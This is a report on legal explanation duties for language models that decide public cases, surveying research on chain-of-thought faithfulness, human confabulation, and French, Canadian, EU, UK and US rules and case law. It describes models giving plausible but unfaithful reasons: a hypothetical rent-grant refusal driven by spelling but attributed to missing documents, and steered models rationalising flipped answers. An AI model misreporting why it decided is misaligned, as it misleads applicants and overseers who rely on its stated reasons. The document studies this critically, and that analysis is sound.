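# What explanation should be required before a language model may decide public cases

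## How a language model comes to explain a decision

Public bodies decide many individual cases, such as benefit claims, permits and fines, and many of these bodies use software for part of this work. Some laws and government contracts impose an explanation condition, which allows this only if someone can explain the system or its decisions. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, seems to meet the condition easily because it will write a fluent explanation of any decision within seconds. Whether that explanation states what produced the decision depends on how the model generates text.

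Suppose a city offers an emergency rent grant, and a language model decides each application. The published rules require a monthly income under 1,500 euros and documented rent arrears. One applicant earns 1,340 euros and encloses a photographed reminder from the landlord, which one clerk would accept as documentation and another might not. The applicant's covering letter is full of spelling mistakes. The model refuses the grant "because the arrears are not documented", but it would have approved the same file with a correctly spelled letter. The refusal doesn't mention the spelling. Since it cites a real rule and fits the file well enough, a supervisor would probably move on to the next case.

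The supposition is realistic. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which changes to spacing, capitalisation or punctuation changed a model's answer. Removing a single comma can change the answer.

### One token at a time

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how a model produces each one. The tokens so far determine the model's internal state, from which it computes a score for every possible next token. A selection rule then either takes the top-scoring token or draws one at random, weighted by the scores. The model adds the new token to the earlier ones and repeats the process.

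A language model can give a reason for refusing an application at three points. It may work through the file in writing before it gives its verdict, and this written reasoning is called its chain of thought. It may write "Refused" and add the reason in the same reply. Or it may give a reason later, for example when a clerk asks two weeks afterwards why the application failed. Any text in which a model gives reasons for its own answer is a self-explanation.

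When a model writes its verdict before its reason, the written reason cannot have caused the verdict. The words "because the arrears are not documented" did not exist yet when the model selected "Refused". The verdict does influence the reason, because the model computes each later word from the text so far, which now includes "Refused", and a sentence that justifies a refusal fits that text better than one that justifies a grant. If a random draw had produced "Granted" instead, the next sentence would quite likely have accepted the landlord's reminder as proof.

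This argument from order is limited because it concerns only the written words. The internal computation that produced "Refused" may have detected a missing document and then also produced the sentence about it, in which case the stated reason would be correct. Models do prepare words in advance. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites analyses in which a model had selected a rhyme word before it wrote the line leading up to it. So a rationale written after the verdict may well be true, but it would read the same if the computation had responded to spelling instead.

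An answer to a later question is weaker evidence of how the model decided, because the question adds tokens and the model replies from a state that did not exist when it refused the grant. Shkolnikov tested how this affects self-reports in two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model saw ten numbered options, with an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same transcript up to that point and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When later asked for the choice, the models named one anyway, and their answers were spread across the ten options. The models could retain a choice that the prompt gave them. When the prompt fixed the secret choice as number 8, about 99.9% of the answer probability went to 8.

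When a random draw put an option into the transcript, the models justified that option. When the experimenter supplied both a choice and a reason at the start, the models repeated that reason. A clerk who asks the model about an old refusal may therefore get a reason the model has just composed to fit the word "Refused", and the clerk can't tell from the reply whether that has happened.

### When the reason comes first

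A model writes its chain of thought before the verdict, so the chain of thought can influence the verdict, unlike an explanation written afterward. But it may have no influence, because the model's answer may already be fixed before it writes the first word.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early answers in five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They trained a probe, a simple statistical tool, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity at the last token before the reasoning began. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probe scored above 0.99 in all five models on questions about whether some social behaviour is acceptable, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, raising one model's accuracy from 65%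 to 90%, which suggests that the models reached those answers while writing.

The same researchers then pushed the models' internal activity towards the opposite answer while the models were writing. This flipped answers more often than an equally strong push in a random direction did, and the written reasoning often changed to match. One model, pushed towards calling a sentence about sport plausible, supported its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on models deciding whether to call an external software tool. The push flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often rationalised the flipped decision.

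In some cases, the chain of thought may still shape the decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two modes of a model that has to decide whether to intervene. When the model answered directly, a probe could read the decision almost perfectly before any writing (0.997). When it reasoned first, the probe at the same position reached 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 possible from the input text alone. Probe results can also be misleading. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) read one model's activity just before it mentioned a wrong candidate in its reasoning. Their probe identified the name about to appear 97% of the time, but the eventual answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. With another model, task and probe, the final answer was easier to detect. An answer that a probe can read early is therefore not necessarily a settled decision. The pushing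 experiments are better evidence because they changed the outcome, although Cox and colleagues worked with models of at most nine billion parameters.

The rent grant looks more like the easy questions than the logic puzzles, because comparing an income with a limit and looking for a document takes few steps. If the pattern in Cox and colleagues' results carries over, the model's written reasoning would contribute least to its decision in cases like this.

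### Faithful and plausible explanations

The refusal letter is plausible but not faithful, as *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines those terms. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other.

"The arrears are not documented" is plausible but unfaithful. "Refused because the letter contains eleven spelling mistakes" would be faithful, but no official would accept it as a ground for refusing rent support. A faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong decision. Suppose the model refused the grant because it misread the applicant's yearly income as monthly, and the explanation gave that reason. The applicant could have the error corrected with one payslip. If the refusal letter instead cited undocumented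 arrears, the applicant would collect better proof of them, which might change nothing.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to that reasoning may be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason for doubt. Models' explanations of their own output tend to have this problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain their previous output and found that the explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow the models' decision process.

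### How people explain their own choices

People also give reasons for their choices that differ from the real causes. This is called confabulation, and the person doing it is not lying.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the best-known evidence. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name, for instance, a detergent. The word pairs raised the rate of target answers such as Tide from 10% to 20%, but the students mostly explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

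Another experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, suggests where such reasons come from. Participants read a job applicant's file in which the researchers varied five details, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. They rated her and then reported how each detail had affected their ratings. A second group guessed, without seeing a file, how such details would affect a judgement. The two groups gave nearly the same answers (correlations of 0.77 to 0.99). For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated with the real effects at 0.94, and the second group's guesses at 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports were poor guides to the real effects, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.14. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people base their reports on a shared theory of what normally causes such a judgement, and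 that the reports are correct when the theory happens to fit.

The rent grant is a close parallel, because the published rules supply the theory of what a refusal should be based on. A reason based on those rules will be right whenever the rules decided the case, but it will sound the same when something else did.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies could not show that people are never accurate. The influence of position also showed up only in the totals, so no single shopper's reason was provably wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to get around this second problem. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the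 experimenter secretly handed over the face the participant had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% on the most generous count. Independent raters found the reasons for swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons for real ones. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had, which cannot have caused the original choice. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

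People may also defend opinions they did not express. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had 160 people fill in a survey on moral questions, then used a hidden paper slip to reverse the wording of two statements. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked minutes before. How often people accept altered answers varies a good deal with the set-up. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of the altered answers in one experiment and 41% in another.

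Newer work is more favourable to people's self-reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes, then state how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the stated weights and those inferred from their choices was between 0.57 and 0.86. Participants also did better than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests some inside knowledge. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article on the stocking case, argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. The older and newer results can be reconciled, because people seem to report well on factors they deliberately weighed and badly on influences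 they would never have counted as reasons, such as the position of a stocking, and spelling in the rent case is an influence of this second kind.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried a version of the card trick on fifteen language models. Each model picked the better of two texts and was then calmly told that it had picked the other one. Nine models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time; the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. The 50 people in Wu's parallel experiment did much worse, missing 91% of swaps. But the models could see their earlier answer. When that answer contained only a label and no reasoning, four models accepted the swap significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. At least some models, then, had relied on rereading the transcript rather than on self-knowledge. Whether human confabulation excuses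 a machine's is a legal question, which this report discusses with the duty to give reasons.

### Two meanings of "post hoc"

Lawyers and machine-learning researchers both call some reasons "post hoc", Latin for "after this", but they mean different things by it. In machine learning, the phrase usually refers to the order in which the model produces its answer and its explanation. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) calls an explanation post hoc if the model writes it after the answer, and contrasts it with a chain of thought, which comes before. Cox and colleagues also apply the term to a chain of thought that the model writes before its answer but after that answer is already fixed internally.

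In law, a rationale is post hoc if the public body first offers it when somebody challenges the decision. A researcher would call "Refused because the arrears are not documented" post hoc because the reason follows the verdict, but a lawyer would not, because the applicant received both in the same letter. If the applicant sued, and the city's engineers then tested the model and reported that the spelling had changed the result, their account would be faithful but legally post hoc.

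## Rules that make explanation a condition of automation

Rules that require an explanation differ mainly in when they require it. France and Finland forbid a public body to automate a decision until it can account for the system. Canada lets the system run but requires an explanation for each person it turns down, and European data protection law mostly requires one only when the person asks. A language model used for the rent grant could fail the French test before it decides any cases, yet appear to pass the Canadian one with letters that cite undocumented arrears.

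### Control before the first decision

French law has the most demanding wording. In 2018 parliament passed a bill that let public authorities make individual decisions based solely on an algorithm, and a group of senators challenged it before the country's constitutional court. They argued that a self-learning algorithm can revise the rules it applies, so the administration could not know the rules behind its own decisions. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the provision because of the limits attached to it.

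The algorithm may assess a person's situation only under rules and criteria that the authority has defined in advance. The decision must mention the algorithm, and the authority must disclose the algorithm's main characteristics to the person on request. If the authority can't do this without breaching a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. If the person files an administrative appeal, officials must decide again without relying exclusively on the algorithm. The authority also may not decide by algorithm alone when the case involves sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. This could rule out fully automated decisions on free-text applications, since someone applying for a rent grant, for example, may mention an illness in the covering letter.

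The last limit is that the authority must control the processing and its changes well enough to explain to the person, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how it applied the processing to them. The Conseil constitutionnel concluded from this that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation cannot be the sole basis of a decision. The duty is now in Article 47 of the French data protection act of 1978. A separate decree lists what a person can obtain on request, including the data used, the parameters that applied to the case and, where appropriate, their weighting.

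A language model may not fall under the ban on self-revising systems. The copy a city runs usually has fixed weights, the numbers that training produced, so it doesn't change its own rules between applications. A supplier's update does change the weights, and the city would have to validate each update. The requirement that rules be defined in advance is harder to meet. The city can write the income limit and the arrears rule into the model's instructions, but training determines what the model accepts as documentation, and spelling can affect that even though no official decided in advance that it should.

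The French text doesn't mention faithfulness, but it comes close to requiring it, because an account of how the authority applied the processing to an applicant is wrong if it mentions only arrears when the processing responded to spelling. The text requires the authority to be able to explain the processing, but doesn't specify how to test that ability before the system goes live. The duty also applies only to decisions based solely on an algorithm, so it doesn't cover a case that a clerk really decides, using the model's draft as one input.

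Finland reaches a similar result through section 53e of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since May 2023. The section lets an authority automate a matter only if it needs no case-by-case consideration, or if a person has already considered the points that do. The decision must follow processing rules that the authority drew up in advance based on the applicable law.

The section doesn't mention machine learning, but it excludes learning systems because it requires processing rules, and a trained model's criteria come from data rather than from rules that officials wrote. The government read the requirement the same way in its bill. Because the exclusion comes from the statute as its drafters understood it, an agency could not lift it by changing its practice. The exclusion does depend on what "processing rules" means, and someone could argue that a detailed written instruction to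 a language model is such a rule. That argument looks weak in the case of the rent grant, where two clerks could disagree about the landlord's reminder even with the rule in front of them.

Under section 53e, the city would have to divide the work on the application between software and a clerk. Software could compare 1,340 euros with the 1,500-euro limit, but a clerk would have to judge the photographed reminder before software could issue the decision. Nobody would need to explain a model's reasoning, because the written rules and the clerk's judgement would together explain the result.

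### Canada's explanation after each refusal

The main Canadian rule is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019), which binds federal departments. Section 6.2.3 of the April 2023 version requires "a meaningful explanation to affected individuals of how and why the decision was made".

The directive is broader than the French rule because it also covers systems that only assist an official. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, expressly includes generative AI. The directive applies to a model that summarises a file for the officer who decides on eligibility, and to a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action. It does not apply to software that merely applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. If a federal department ran the rent grant,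 the directive would cover a model that judged the landlord's reminder but might not cover a program that checked the income limit.

For some years the directive required a "meaningful" explanation without defining one. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck* (2022) noted that the directive had no criteria for a meaningful explanation. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper and not the government's official view, also found the approach lacking because the term was unclear. The government then amended the directive in April 2023, and Appendix C now lists what an explanation must cover.

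The list depends on the impact of the decision, which the directive grades from Level I (little or none) to Level IV (very high). At Level I the department only publishes a general explanation of common results. From Level II upwards it must also write to the client in plain language whenever it denies a benefit or service or takes regulatory action. The letter has to cover:

- the role of the system in the decision
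- the training data and the client's data, with their source and method of collection, as applicable
- the criteria for evaluating the client's data and the operations applied to them
- the system's output and whatever the client needs to interpret it
- a justification of the decision, including "the principal factors that led to it"

This only partly answers the complaint about missing criteria. The list sets out the topics an explanation must cover but includes no test of whether the explanation is correct. Some of its wording is causal, though, so if spelling led to the refusal, a letter that names only undocumented arrears has left out a principal factor. A department could discover this by correcting the spelling and running the file again, but Appendix C doesn't require that check for each explanation. The directive does require testing before launch for unintended biases and other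 unfair influences, which might reveal the effect of spelling if the testers thought to look for it.

A later draft came closer to requiring the real causes. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed giving the client a description of "how the system came to the output it did". It would also have required the department to explain how officers used the output. Its examples of principal factors were a decision tree (a fixed sequence of branching questions), scoring, or the weights of certain factors. These examples suit older kinds of software. A language model has no decision tree, and its billions of internal weights don't correspond to factors such as income or arrears.

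The directive changed again on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the amendments increased transparency, strengthened the accountability of senior officials and improved testing and monitoring.

Before launch, the department has to score its own system using the questionnaire described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover the algorithm's ability to explain how it arrives at outputs. The mitigation questions cover, among many other things, reasons for decisions that the system itself produces. A department that scores at least 80% on mitigation may deduct 15% from its risk score.

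Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the department may lower the score to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. Under the 2023 text, a human has to make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II. A language model's self-explanations could therefore be one of many items that help remove the human from the decision. The instructions also tell a department to choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. On a risk question, not knowing how a model reaches its outputs therefore lowers the assessed impact, which seems backwards.

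The department must consult at least one qualified expert at Levels II and III and at least two at Level IV, and it must publish the review or a summary. But these experts review the system before launch and don't compare later letters with what the model did in each case.

### Rights to information in Europe

Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person, on request, to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision with legal or similarly significant effects rests solely on automated processing. "Logic" could mean the general design of a system or the way it treated one file. In Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice of the European Union chose a reading close to the second, which requires a description of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data.

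Article 13 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make its operation "sufficiently transparent" for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives the affected person a right to obtain from that organisation "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so a system that decides the rent grant would probably qualify.

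Neither article expressly requires a faithful explanation of the model's output. Article 13 is about what the city's staff can interpret, and a fluent self-explanation from the model could make them wrongly believe they understand its output. Article 86 separates the system's role from the main elements of the decision, so a city could describe the role accurately ("the model recommended refusal and a clerk confirmed it") and still repeat the model's unreliable reason as a main element. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, suggests that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment may help to define the scope of Article 86. That would favour the person, because the focus would move from the system's role to the principles actually applied.

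Under the Act as adopted, Articles 13 and 86 apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for listed high-risk systems, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not cover Article 86, which is in another chapter, but the right that article grants depends on whether a system is classified as high-risk, and the proposal did cover the classification rules.

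The new Article 22C of the United Kingdom's version of the GDPR took effect on 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator, confirms in *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement* that all the new data protection provisions are in force. Article 22C applies to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must give the person information about such decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

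"Information about decisions" is a weaker requirement than "meaningful information about the logic involved". A notice that the city refused the grant by automated means might satisfy the wording alone. But people need to know the basis for a refusal to contest it, so the duty to make contesting possible arguably requires some explanation. People also still have the right of access, and the ICO's *What rights do people have?* deals separately with what organisations must tell them under that right.

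### Notice and explanation in the United States

In March 2024 the White House budget office issued memo M-24-10, which set minimum practices for federal agencies whose AI affected people's rights. An agency had to notify people when its use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as the denial of a benefit. The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and information on any right to appeal.

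The memo required agencies to meet any explanation duties they already had, but it did not create a general duty to explain. In a note on what a good explanation might contain, it acknowledged that an exact account of an AI decision may not be technically feasible and recommended describing the data, the system's design and the context of the decision. The note also recommended that explanations be technologically valid. This is closer to faithfulness than anything in Article 22C, but applicants cannot enforce it because it is only a recommendation.

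Memo M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 in April 2025. For "high-impact" AI, it kept the requirements for testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and access to human review or appeal. It dropped the general duty to tell people when AI contributed to an adverse decision, along with the passage on explanations. Agencies still have to explain a decision where a statute or constitutional due process requires it. Removing the notice requirement weakens the remaining right to appeal, since applicants who don't know that a model was used on their file have little reason to ask whether it made an error.

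Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, set out a fuller duty to explain. It required organisations using high-risk AI to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how and to what degree the system contributed, and the type and source of the data. This is more exact than Article 86 because an outsider could in principle measure how much a system contributed. Lawmakers postponed the act in 2025 and continued to debate a narrower replacement, so the 2024 wording shows how such a duty could be written but may not reflect what organisations in Colorado must tell people today.

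### What a purchase contract can secure

A city that owes its residents an explanation will usually have bought the model from a supplier. If the contract gives the city access only to the model's answers, the city has to rely on the supplier's explanation or on one the model generates.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) provide ready-made contract terms for public buyers. The February 2025 version is a working document without official status. Its Article 6 repeats the standard in Article 13 of the AI Act, so the system must be "sufficiently transparent" for the buyer to interpret its output. The supplier must also implement at least the measures in Annex E before delivery, but Annex E is blank except for an instruction to describe the measures there.

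The strength of the requirement then depends on who fills in the blank. A buyer with technical staff could require the supplier to rerun a sample of refused applications with the spelling corrected and report how many results changed. A buyer without such staff may well accept the supplier's proposal, and "the system produces a written reason for every decision" would look reasonable. The clauses require tests before delivery, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, to show whether the system complies with them. But they supply no metric for explanations, and the supplier carries out the conformity assessment itself.

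Article 14 is much stronger, but it is optional. On request, the supplier must help the buyer explain the role of the system and the main elements of a decision. It must also provide all the information needed to explain "how the AI System produced a particular output", and the affected person must have the opportunity to verify this. Of the texts discussed here, this one comes closest to explicitly requiring faithfulness, because a person can verify an explanation only against what the system actually did.

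A further optional paragraph extends the duty to source code, technical specifications and training data. These may not be enough for a language model, because the source code describes how the model computes each token and the training data show what it learned from, but neither shows why it refused a particular applicant. A contract can't secure that explanation if nobody knows how to produce it. Many suppliers also build on another company's model and have never seen its training data. The Commission's clauses on data reflect a related difficulty, since they presuppose that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data sets.

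Article 20 lets the buyer commission an audit once a year or after a substantial modification, use an independent auditor and publish the conclusions. A supplier that fails to remedy a defect in time is in default. But the auditor checks whether the supplier has met the contract, so a vague Annex E leaves the auditor with few clear requirements to check.

The Society for Computers and Law, a British association for technology lawyers, instead uses "Good Industry Practice" as the standard in its sample explainability clause. This common contract term means the skill and care expected of a competent supplier in the same trade. The standard works well in trades with settled methods, such as electrical wiring. But if most suppliers of language models treated self-explanations as sufficient, a supplier could argue that providing them met the clause, even if they were unfaithful.

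Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of public procurement law at the University of Bristol, objects that such clauses leave the standard to suppliers. The objection applies to both texts, but more strongly to the one that uses "Good Industry Practice", because that term refers directly to what suppliers do. Annex E gives the choice to the buyer, so the supplier gains control only if the buyer doesn't know what to write. This will often happen, because a public body with the expertise to specify a test of faithfulness would have less need of model clauses.

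There is still a reasonable case for flexible clauses. A permit office and a benefits office need different explanations, and a method that suits a scoring formula may be useless for a language model. Canada's draft shows the risk of being too specific, since its decision trees and factor weights already fit language models badly. A flexible clause can also cover new and better methods without being redrafted. A clause would answer Sanchez-Graells if it left the method open but specified the result, for example by stating how often an explanation must correctly predict what the system does when a fact changes. Neither the Commission's clauses nor the Society's clause contains such a figure.

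Canada's directive secures access to proprietary systems, which is more useful than a promise of explainability. Under the 2023 text, if a department uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to access and test it, including every released version, when an audit, investigation or court case requires it. The government may also authorise outside experts to do so, and the supplier must deliver all released versions to the department for safekeeping. In its May 2026 guidance, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still refers departments to this right but warns that trade secrets and licences may limit it.

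Keeping old versions matters for the rent grant because, if the supplier has updated the model since the refusal, correcting the spelling and running the file again tests the wrong system. With the old version, an expert could run both letters through the model that refused the grant and compare the results. But many suppliers offer their best models only as an online service and may refuse to deliver a copy, in which case a department would have to choose another model or seek an exception.

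Under M-25-22, the United States' companion memo on buying AI, agencies must include contract terms that let them comply with the risk practices in M-25-21, such as testing and monitoring. M-25-21 has no separate duty to explain individual decisions, so the contract terms don't have to include one, and an agency that wants faithful explanations has to ask for them on its own initiative.

The table lists the rules by what they require. "Implied" means that a rule's wording makes sense only if the explanation is correct, but its text includes no test of whether it is.

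| Rule | What to explain | When | To whom | Who checks | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Article 47 | How the authority applied the processing to the person | Ability needed before use; main characteristics on request | The person concerned | Officials on appeal, then courts | Implied |
| Finland, section 53e | No model to explain; the decision follows written rules | Rules drawn up before use | No separate duty in this section | Officials on review, then courts | Secured by the rules themselves |
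| Canada, section 6.2.3 (2023 text) | How and why the department decided, with principal factors | With each refusal from Level II | The client | The department; experts before launch | Implied |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The logic involved | On request | The person concerned | Data protection authorities and courts | Implied by the Court's reading |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Information about the decision | No fixed moment | The person concerned | The ICO and courts | No |
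| AI Act, Article 13 | Enough to interpret the output | Before use | The organisation using the system | The provider, then national authorities | Not expressly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request after the decision | The affected person | National authorities and courts | Not expressly |
| US memo M-25-21 | No separate duty | None | Nobody | The agency | No |
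| EU model clauses, Article 6 | Enough to interpret the output; measures in Annex E | Before delivery | The buyer | The supplier, then the buyer's auditor | Only if the buyer writes it in |
| EU model clauses, Article 14 (optional) | How the system produced a particular output | On the buyer's request | The buyer and the affected person | The affected person and the buyer's auditor | Implied, with a chance to verify |
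| Society for Computers and Law clause | Whatever good industry practice requires | As the contract provides | The buyer | The buyer | Only if the industry expects it |

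## What the law accepts as adequate reasons

Most of these rules require an explanation but don't define a good one. Courts will probably judge explanations by the law on adequate reasons, meaning reasons that meet a public body's legal duty to justify its decision. Judges developed that law for human officials, and the duty varies from country to country. In *AI and Public Law*, Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, notes that English law has no general duty to give reasons. A statute may impose one, and judges usually imply one where the decision resembles a court's or where fairness requires it.

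### What reasons are for

Reasons let people contest a decision. If the city tells the rent applicant that it doesn't accept photographed reminders, the applicant can send a bank statement instead, or argue that the published rules allow photographs.

Reasons also let a court review the decision. Oxford University Press' *Reasons* cites Cunningham, in which the English Court of Appeal required a civil service appeal board to give reasons. Nobody could appeal against the board's rulings, and without reasons a court could not judge whether those rulings were lawful. In Doody, the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary who sets a life prisoner's minimum term must show "how his mind is working".

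Having to write reasons can also discipline the decision-maker. A clerk inclined to refuse a badly spelled application has to find a ground to put in the letter, and may notice there isn't one. The same applies to a language model only if it writes a chain of thought before the verdict and that reasoning influences the verdict.

Giving reasons also shows respect. Sales bases procedural fairness partly on dignity, because the law acknowledges people's value when it gives them notice and lets them put their case. A reasoned reply shows applicants that somebody considered what they sent. If the reply gives arrears as the reason but the model reacted to the applicant's spelling, that assurance is false.

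An unfaithful explanation may still show a court that lawful grounds for the refusal existed, but the people running the system can't learn from it what to correct.

Courts require three things of reasons, although judges seldom separate them. The reasons must be intelligible and answer the main points in dispute (sufficiency), they must have been the body's grounds when it made its decision (timing), and they must be its real grounds (authenticity).

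### Sufficiency

The best-known English test comes from the House of Lords in *South Bucks v Porter* (2004). Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Gypsy in serious ill-health, lived without planning permission on land she owned in the Green Belt, where restrictions on development are strict. A planning inspector allowed her to stay because of her personal circumstances. The Court of Appeal wanted "a much fuller analysis", but the House of Lords found the inspector's reasoning clear and ample, with "no mystery as to what moved the inspector".

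Under the test, readers must be able to understand why the body decided as it did and what it concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". The reasons can be brief and needn't mention every consideration, but they must not leave a substantial doubt about whether the body made a legal error, for example by misunderstanding a policy. A challenge to inadequate reasons succeeds only if they have substantially prejudiced the person who brings it.

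American courts look more closely at the link between evidence and result. In State Farm (1983), the US Supreme Court reviewed an agency's decision to scrap a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars. It held that an agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. The agency had concluded that automatic belts might do little good, but it had not considered requiring airbags alone, so the Court found its explanation inadequate.

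Canadian courts usually review decisions for reasonableness. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a decision as a whole must be "transparent, intelligible and justified". A court looks at the official's decision and the justification offered for it, and doesn't ask what it would have decided itself. *Vavilov* also requires reasons to reflect the stakes when a decision severely affects someone. *South Bucks* applies the same standard of reasoning however important the matter is, and only the amount of detail required varies with the issues. A tenant who faces eviction without the rent grant could therefore ask for more justification in Canada than in England.

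Sufficiency is the easiest of the three demands for a language model to meet, because a court mostly checks it by reading the decision letter against the file and the law. The House of Lords repeated an older warning that the duty should not test officials' "skill in draftsmanship rather than the substance of their reasoning". The judge who gave that warning was worried about sound decisions explained in clumsy letters. A language model creates the opposite risk, because it writes well even when the decision is bad. Judges who read letters generously to protect honest but awkward officials would read the model's letters just as generously, although those letters don't need it.

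### Timing

In the United States, the timing rule comes from SEC v. Chenery (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had relied on principles from earlier court rulings to stop managers from converting shares they bought during their company's reorganisation. The Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the order. The Commission's lawyers offered other grounds, but the Court refused to consider them because the Commission had not acted on them. The Commission then made the same order on grounds of its own, and the Court upheld it in 1947. A public body may therefore reach the same result again, but it must actually decide on the new ground.

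The English counterpart is *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov* (1995). A man who had moved from Greece applied to the council for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to check his account, got no reply and refused. After he challenged the refusal, the responsible officer gave a different reason in a sworn statement: the man had accommodation available in Greece. The Court of Appeal would not let the council replace its reasons. It said later evidence should generally provide "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction", for instance by correcting a slip in the wording.

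In *Ermakov*, the court refused to accept the officer's new reason, even though the officer said it was the true one. *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013) describes a similar result in *Lanner*, a case from the same year. A parish council challenged a planning decision whose official reasons misapplied a policy on the size of developments. The planning authority then produced evidence that its committee had understood the policy correctly at the meeting. The trial judge accepted this, but the Court of Appeal held that the official record should prevail.

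A 2020 Upper Tribunal ruling lists four situations in which a body may rely on reasons it gave after a challenge, including when the new reasons clarify the old ones and when they amount to a fresh decision. Sales would also give automated systems some latitude if they gave no reasons at the time, because having to give them immediately might slow the systems down. But the judge would not let a public body use retrospective justifications to escape the duty to give reasons, and wants courts to examine late reasons carefully.

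Language models hardly need this latitude, because they can put a reason in every letter and so will nearly always give reasons on time. But timing is then much weaker evidence that a reason is genuine. A human official's reason deserves more trust if it was written before the dispute, because the official had no challenge to answer at that point. A language model can fit its reason to the verdict within the same reply, long before anyone complains, so its letter would satisfy Ermakov even if the reason were a rationalisation.

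### Authenticity

The leading American case on authenticity is Department of Commerce v New York (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. According to Courthouse News, the trial judge found that Ross had been looking into the question long before the Justice Department asked for it.

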